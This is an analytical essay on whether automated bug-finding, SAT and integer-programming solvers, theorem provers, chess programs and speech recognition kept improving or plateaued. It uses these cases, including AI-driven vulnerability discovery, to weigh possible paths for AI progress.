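Coverity began selling such a tool in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), written by the tool's developers, reports that a reasonable tool always found bugs in a large, previously unchecked system. Even their first primitive version found hundreds, and checking ten times as much code turned up ten times as many bugs. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed the tool for more than a billion lines of code in total. A separate programme for open-source software grew from 35 projects in 2006 to more than 300, with over 15,000 bugs fixed, according to Maxwell,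 who presented it for Coverity.

Coverity's static analyser found plenty of bugs, but once more than about 30% of its reports were false alarms, developers began to ignore it and dismissed real bugs along with the false ones. They also rejected true reports they didn't understand. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows writing one place past the end of an array. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20% and, when it had to choose, usually preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs. For years it left out checks for timing errors between parallel tasks because such errors were too difficult to explain to users, though not too difficult to find.

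Customers could object to improvements. One company had fixed 1,200 of about 2,400 reported errors when it installed a newer version of the tool, and the count jumped to 3,600. If the unfixed errors were still among them, the new version had found about 2,400 more. The manager was furious, because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work. Coverity tried to limit such changes to less than 5% of reports per release. This ruled out many better methods of analysis, so part of the levelling off was deliberate.

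Language models have made false alarms much less of an obstacle, as Anthropic's reports to curl showed. But developers' attention is still scarce, and thousands of bugs reported by AI were still unfixed in November. In Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*, Niels Provos, who has worked on security at Google and Stripe, similarly expects cheap discovery to change less than the headlines suggest, because companies already have more known vulnerabilities than they can handle.

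### Each bug hunter runs out

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 of these programmes on the platform HackerOne. Most had a burst of finds within weeks of launch. After that, the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme ten times as old still receives about 40% as many reports per week. This decline is much slower than the 1/t decline of repeated testing.

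Individual researchers run out faster. The study compared how often a researcher reached a kth bug with the total reward earned by then:

| Where the researcher looks | How often researchers reach a kth bug | Total reward by then | Expected payoff when k doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme | Proportional to k^−1.85 | Proportional to k^1.40 | Falls 27% |
| All programmes | Proportional to k^−1.05 | Proportional to k^1.24 | Rises 14% |

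People therefore have an incentive to move to new programmes. When one opened, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports that month, so part of the decline in older programmes comes from people leaving and is not evidence of how many bugs remain.

Newcomers made up for much of this. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.1, so a programme with twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher has a different mix of skills and can find some bugs that others miss. Part of this correlation may exist because programmes with many easy bugs attract more researchers.

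A new language model can find bugs in software that fuzzers have already tested. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* cites a test in which Anthropic ran two models on about 1,000 such projects from OSS-Fuzz. Claude Opus 4.6 caused around 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds and one more serious crash. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and a handful of worse ones, and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

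But a new model is often better than earlier ones as well as different from them, while a human newcomer is usually just different. The model may also share more blind spots with its predecessor than a new researcher shares with earlier ones, especially if the same company trained both models on similar data. Running the same model again is more like sending back a researcher who has already looked. There are only a few families of leading models, compared with thousands of bug hunters, so AI cannot rely on variety as much, and its further finds depend more on each generation being more capable.

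### Will language models repeat the pattern?

In March 2026, Ptacek predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that AI agents would soon do much, perhaps most, of the important work of finding vulnerabilities. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, argues that a shortage of expert attention had protected most software. The best researchers studied browsers, because a working attack on one brought money and status. Few bothered with printers, routers or hospital databases. An agent can search all of them, and its training already covers the published types of flaw.

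In *Vulnerability research is cooked* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter replied sarcastically that fuzzers had been supposed to find all the bugs too. Another expected an initial wave of vulnerabilities, after which only new code would bring more. According to a reply that appears to be Ptacek's, fuzzers produced a rush of vulnerabilities, especially once companies ran them on large clusters and adopted tools like AFL, but the field then settled at "a new floor" and research looked much as it had before.

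The reply gives two reasons to expect more from language models. The first is that they can write working attacks as well as find bugs, while fuzzers leave behind many crashes that nobody has checked. The second is that a model reads the code and works out what could go wrong, while a fuzzer only detects that a program crashed.

The second difference matters most for the bugs that remain to be found. Many file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file. If a fuzzer changes one byte, the checksum no longer matches, and the program rejects the file before running the code that follows the check. A nearly correct checksum is rejected like any other wrong one, so AFL's method of building on partial progress doesn't help. In a Hacker News discussion of the Firefox finds, a commenter points out that a model can read the formula and calculate the checksum. A model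 can also look for logic bugs that never cause a crash. Models therefore bring these flaws within reach, much as a new fuzz target or sanitizer would, without anyone having to write one first.

Models also improve faster than fuzzers did. In 2024 OSS-Fuzz still relied on AFL's basic method of changing inputs and keeping those that reached new code. Mythos Preview came out about two months after Opus 4.6. If new models keep finding flaws that older ones cannot, the next surge of discoveries may begin before the last has faded, and yield may not settle at a low, steady rate for some time.

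Other differences could make the easy flaws run out sooner. Fuzzing takes hours of preparation for each program, according to CERT Polska (2026), a Polish cybersecurity team that is now automating this work. Carlini's scripts for searching code with Claude are simple, and Ptacek says anyone could write them in 15 minutes. Fuzzing spread from project to project over decades, so it kept reaching new targets. Models can search most accessible code within a year or two, so most projects will see their first burst of finds, and the decline that follows, at about the same time.

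Events since March support Ptacek's forecast of a surge, but after eight months it is too early to tell whether a floor will follow. One researcher quoted in the essay agrees that agents will find serious flaws almost everywhere, but expects them to be variations on published techniques. Many of the most advanced methods have never been written down, and models may not rediscover them. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026) largely agrees, but adds that most attackers don't need such methods. Professional testers still break into company networks with long-known techniques.

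## What solvers, provers and chess programs did after their first successes

Performance records for programs that solve logic puzzles, plan production, prove theorems and play chess go back decades. Researchers can often run old and new versions on the same problems, which separates the effect of better methods from that of faster computers more clearly than counting bugs can. Most of these programs kept improving long after their first successes, but some slowed sharply. Speech recognition, which has an equally long record, barely improved for years.

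### SAT solvers

A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" is true when exactly one of a and b is true. A formula with n variables has 2^n combinations of true and false values, so a solver can't try them all when n is large.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on an old computer and a new one. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems:

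| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

On average, upgrading only the computer led to 27 more solved problems, and upgrading only the solvers led to 41 more. Upgrading both led to 138 more, so each made the other more useful, perhaps partly because developers had tuned the new solvers for modern computers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, though they warn that other problems might give a different result.

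An idea from the late 1990s greatly improved solvers. When a solver's guesses lead to a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against that combination. Satz, a 1998 solver of the older type, solved only nine of the 200 problems even on the 2019 computer.

Progress continued after that, but more slowly. On the 2019 computer, a solver from 2003 solved 93 of 200 problems, one from 2008 solved 178 and one from 2019 solved 195. Much of the flattening occurred because the later solvers had few problems left to gain. Adjusted for that limit with the logistic formula for test scores, the gain in ability was 2.2 units in the first five years and 1.6 in the next 11.

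### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best plan when all the costs and limits are simple sums. For example, it can find the mix of products that earns a factory the most from limited steel and labour. Integer programming is much harder because some of the quantities, such as the number of factories a company opens, must also be whole numbers.

Linear programming solvers kept improving after the early 1980s, when many people thought the field had matured after nearly 40 years of work. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) calls that belief "totally wrong". In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a very different method, which also revived interest in improving the old one. From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made a leading solver about 3,300 times as fast, and better computers multiplied its speed by another 1,600.

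Progress then slowed. Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms after 2004, and slides from Gurobi (2017), the solver company where Bixby worked, still reported little progress. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured a ninefold gain from algorithms over those two decades and about a 20-fold gain from hardware. Algorithmic gains had therefore fallen from about 66% a year to about 12%. By then most users considered linear programming a solved problem, so they had less need for faster methods. Graphics chips have since brought further gains, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

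Progress in integer programming paused for longer and resumed more suddenly. Commercial solvers used much the same basic methods from the early 1970s to the late 1990s, while mathematicians published decades of theory that hardly any of these solvers used. In 1998 the developers of the CPLEX solver added as many of these ideas as they could, and the new version was more than ten times as fast as the previous one.

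How much integer programming has slowed since then depends on the measure. Bixby compared each version of CPLEX with the next on identical computers and multiplied the gains, which gave a 29,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2007. But Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the first and last of these versions that found only a 68-fold speedup. The direct comparison stopped each run after 30,000 seconds (about eight hours). The old version solved only 15% of the problems in that time and could have needed far longer for the rest. Bixby used the same limit, but it distorts comparisons between consecutive versions less.

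Koch and colleagues found that better algorithms made solvers 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, or about 22% faster each year. That is far below the 90% a year implied by Bixby's figure, but only somewhat below the 30% implied by the direct comparison. The 50-fold figure leaves out problems that only the new solvers could solve, which made up 149 of the 240 problems in one test set. The old solvers failed on these even with a day on a modern computer, while the new ones typically took less than two minutes.

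More computing power would not have helped the old solvers much. Across all the test sets, they took between two hours and a day on only 14 problems. They solved most of the others sooner or not at all, so solving the rest required better methods. Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea now helps solve fewer problems than the last, but that every new release still brings significant gains.

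### The Mizar library

Mizar, a proof assistant older than Lean, has a large library of theorems that people have formalised. Researchers have tested automatic provers on this library for more than 20 years. These provers search for proofs by fixed logical rules and don't use large language models.

*MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013) reported that such provers could prove 40.6% of the theorems without help. Ten years later, *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) reported 58.4% on the same version of the library, with seven minutes of computing per theorem. Over the same period, the share rose from 56% to 75.5% when the provers also received a list of the earlier results used in the human-written proof, or a similar list chosen by machine.

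Most of the improvement came from machine learning. The researchers trained models on successful proofs to choose which earlier results to use and which step to try next. They then added the new proofs to the training data and trained the models again, repeatedly. The best single method proved almost as many theorems in 30 seconds as the 2013 collection of methods had in seven minutes. Faster computers probably helped too, but the researchers did not measure how much.

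Using the lists of earlier results, provers raised the share of theorems proved by 7.8 percentage points between June 2020 and January 2021, but by only 2.1 over the next eight months. Progress resumed when *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (Jakubův, Janota and Urban, 2024) used cvc5, a different kind of prover that tries out specific cases of general statements. cvc5 proved 3,021 of the 14,163 remaining theorems, which raised the total to 80.7%.

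About half of those 3,021 proofs needed improvements to cvc5, such as new settings found by an automatic search. The search sometimes found strong settings after several days without progress. With ten minutes instead of one, cvc5 solved almost 50% more problems, while an older prover called E solved only 11% more. A plateau in one prover's results was therefore poor evidence about how many theorems another could prove, or about what more computing would achieve.

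### Chess

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger player will score in games between them. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. On average, programs gained 38 Elo points a year, rising from novice level to far above any human. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, enough to score about 80% against a previously equal opponent.

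Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings. But this figure overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were improving their methods at the same time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played about as well as Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The supercomputer Deep Blue reached that level several years later.

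Whether chess programs levelled off also depends on the measure. If a program equal to the world champion gains 242 rating points from each of three tenfold increases in computing power, its rating rises steadily, but its expected score against the champion rises by less each time, from 50% to 80%, 94% and 98.5%. For someone who only wants to beat people, progress ended long ago. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, though chess programs may keep improving with more computing power.

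### A plateau in speech recognition

Speech recognition had a real plateau in the 2000s. The standard test, Switchboard, consists of telephone conversations between strangers, and the score is the percentage of words a system gets wrong. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, give the following history:

| Year | Words wrong | Main method |
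|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | Older statistical models |
| 2000 | 19.3% | The same, with careful engineering |
| 2004 | 15.2% | The same, at its height |
| Early 2010s | 12–14% | Neural networks, in much simpler systems |
| 2015 | 8.0% | Several neural networks combined, with more data |

The error rate more than halved between 1995 and 2000, then fell by only about a fifth in the next four years. Saon and colleagues list no further milestone for the older approach after 2004. The table doesn't show how much effort people made in those years, so part of the pause may reflect less effort.

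Neural networks ended the plateau around 2011. Researchers had long known their basic structure, but faster computers and more recordings made them practical. They also benefited more from scale. Speech recognition systems divide speech into many small categories of sound. IBM's older system stopped improving beyond about 10,000 categories because each one needed its own data. The neural networks kept improving up to about 32,000 because they shared what they learned across categories.

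In 2015 Saon and colleagues expected speech recognition systems to match human accuracy within the next decade. The best systems did so in about two years, getting fewer than 6% of words wrong, roughly the same error rate as professional transcribers in one test.

### Chains of S-curves

One common view treats long-run progress as a chain of S-curves. Each method improves quickly for a while and then levels off, and progress continues if another method takes over. Suppose that each new method takes five years to raise performance tenfold and then stops improving:

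| Years | New method every 5 years | New method every 10 years | No second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

After five years, all three columns are the same. The turning point of even a single S-curve is hard to date, and here a forecaster would also need to know when the next method will arrive. Past gaps between methods varied widely: about seven years in speech recognition before neural networks, about a decade in linear programming before a new burst of ideas, and more than 20 years in integer programming.

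This view explains past pauses well, but it is almost impossible to disprove, because its supporters can call any flat stretch a gap between two curves. It is useful for prediction only if they can name the next method in advance. Reasoning models may have started a new curve for language models in 2024, but nobody knows how long it will last or which method will follow it.

Several of the ideas that ended these pauses were old. Decades of integer programming theory had gone unused, and a method from 1954 became a general-purpose tool for linear programming only around 1990. AI agents can already write and test code quickly, so they might shorten pauses that can be ended by putting an old idea into practice. Pauses that only a new idea can end, such as Karmarkar's method in 1984, could last longer, since leading models did poorly when Owen and Bye asked them to invent a training method.

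### The rising cost of new ideas

Finding the next method can also take more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × progress per researcher

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper finds that each researcher's contribution to growth also fell in many other industries, but growth continued because research effort rose fast enough to make up for it. Progress therefore doesn't have to level off when ideas get harder to find, but it slows if research effort stops growing fast enough.

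Oil companies face the same problem with a supply that really does run out. Thompson and colleagues studied BP's exploratory offshore wells. With a fixed amount of computing power for analysing the seabed, the share of successful wells fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised it by 43 points. At those rates, BP had to slightly more than double its computing power every year just to keep its success rate constant. (This is one company's record, and the researchers left out three others because their data were too sparse or unreliable.)

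If AI supplies the research effort, that effort could grow much faster than a human workforce, but a single large increase would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose Moore's law had about 21 doublings, one every two years, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each doubling would then have taken about 15% more work than the last. If AI suddenly multiplied the effort by ten and the effort then stayed constant, the next doubling would take ten weeks or so instead of two years. Each later doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and after 17 doublings, or about 13 years, the pace would be back to one every two years. Without AI, 17 doublings would have taken 34 years.

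This example is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that ten times the effort brings ten times the progress, even if computing power for experiments is scarce. But AI's contribution may keep growing after the first jump, and growth of only 15% per doubling would be enough to prevent a slowdown in this example.

### How far the comparisons go

Fields with long records make lasting progress look more common than it is, because a method that people abandoned after three years leaves no 20-year series. Fichte and colleagues could not even get BerkMin, a well-known and successful early SAT solver, to run on a modern system. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that linear programming attracted commercial interest for an unusually long time, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adds that some other fields stagnated.

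The gains are also hard to compare, because a solver's tenfold speedup, a prover's ten-percentage-point rise in the share of a library it can prove and a chess program's gain of 242 Elo points are measured on different scales. Averages over many problems can hide pauses in progress on some of them, because others keep improving. Commercial developers also tune their solvers to well-known test problems, which exaggerates the gains.

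A better general language model can improve at security and mathematics at the same time, and it can help write the code for its successor, whereas a better SAT solver doesn't improve chess programs. This could make progress faster than in the older cases. But a problem with training general models could also slow both fields at once, while the older programs slowed at different times and for different reasons. Solver developers could keep working on modest budgets. The leading AI companies spend billions of dollars each quarter, so their progress depends much more on investors' willingness to keep funding them.

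Given those limits, the cases support a wide range of paths for AI. Capability could rise steadily for decades if computing power kept growing exponentially, as it did for chess programs. Gains could shrink to a fraction of their earlier rate, as in linear programming after 2004, or nearly stop for seven to 20 years or more until people adopted a different method. None of these programs stopped improving for good, but a field that stalled permanently early on would probably not have left a record this long.
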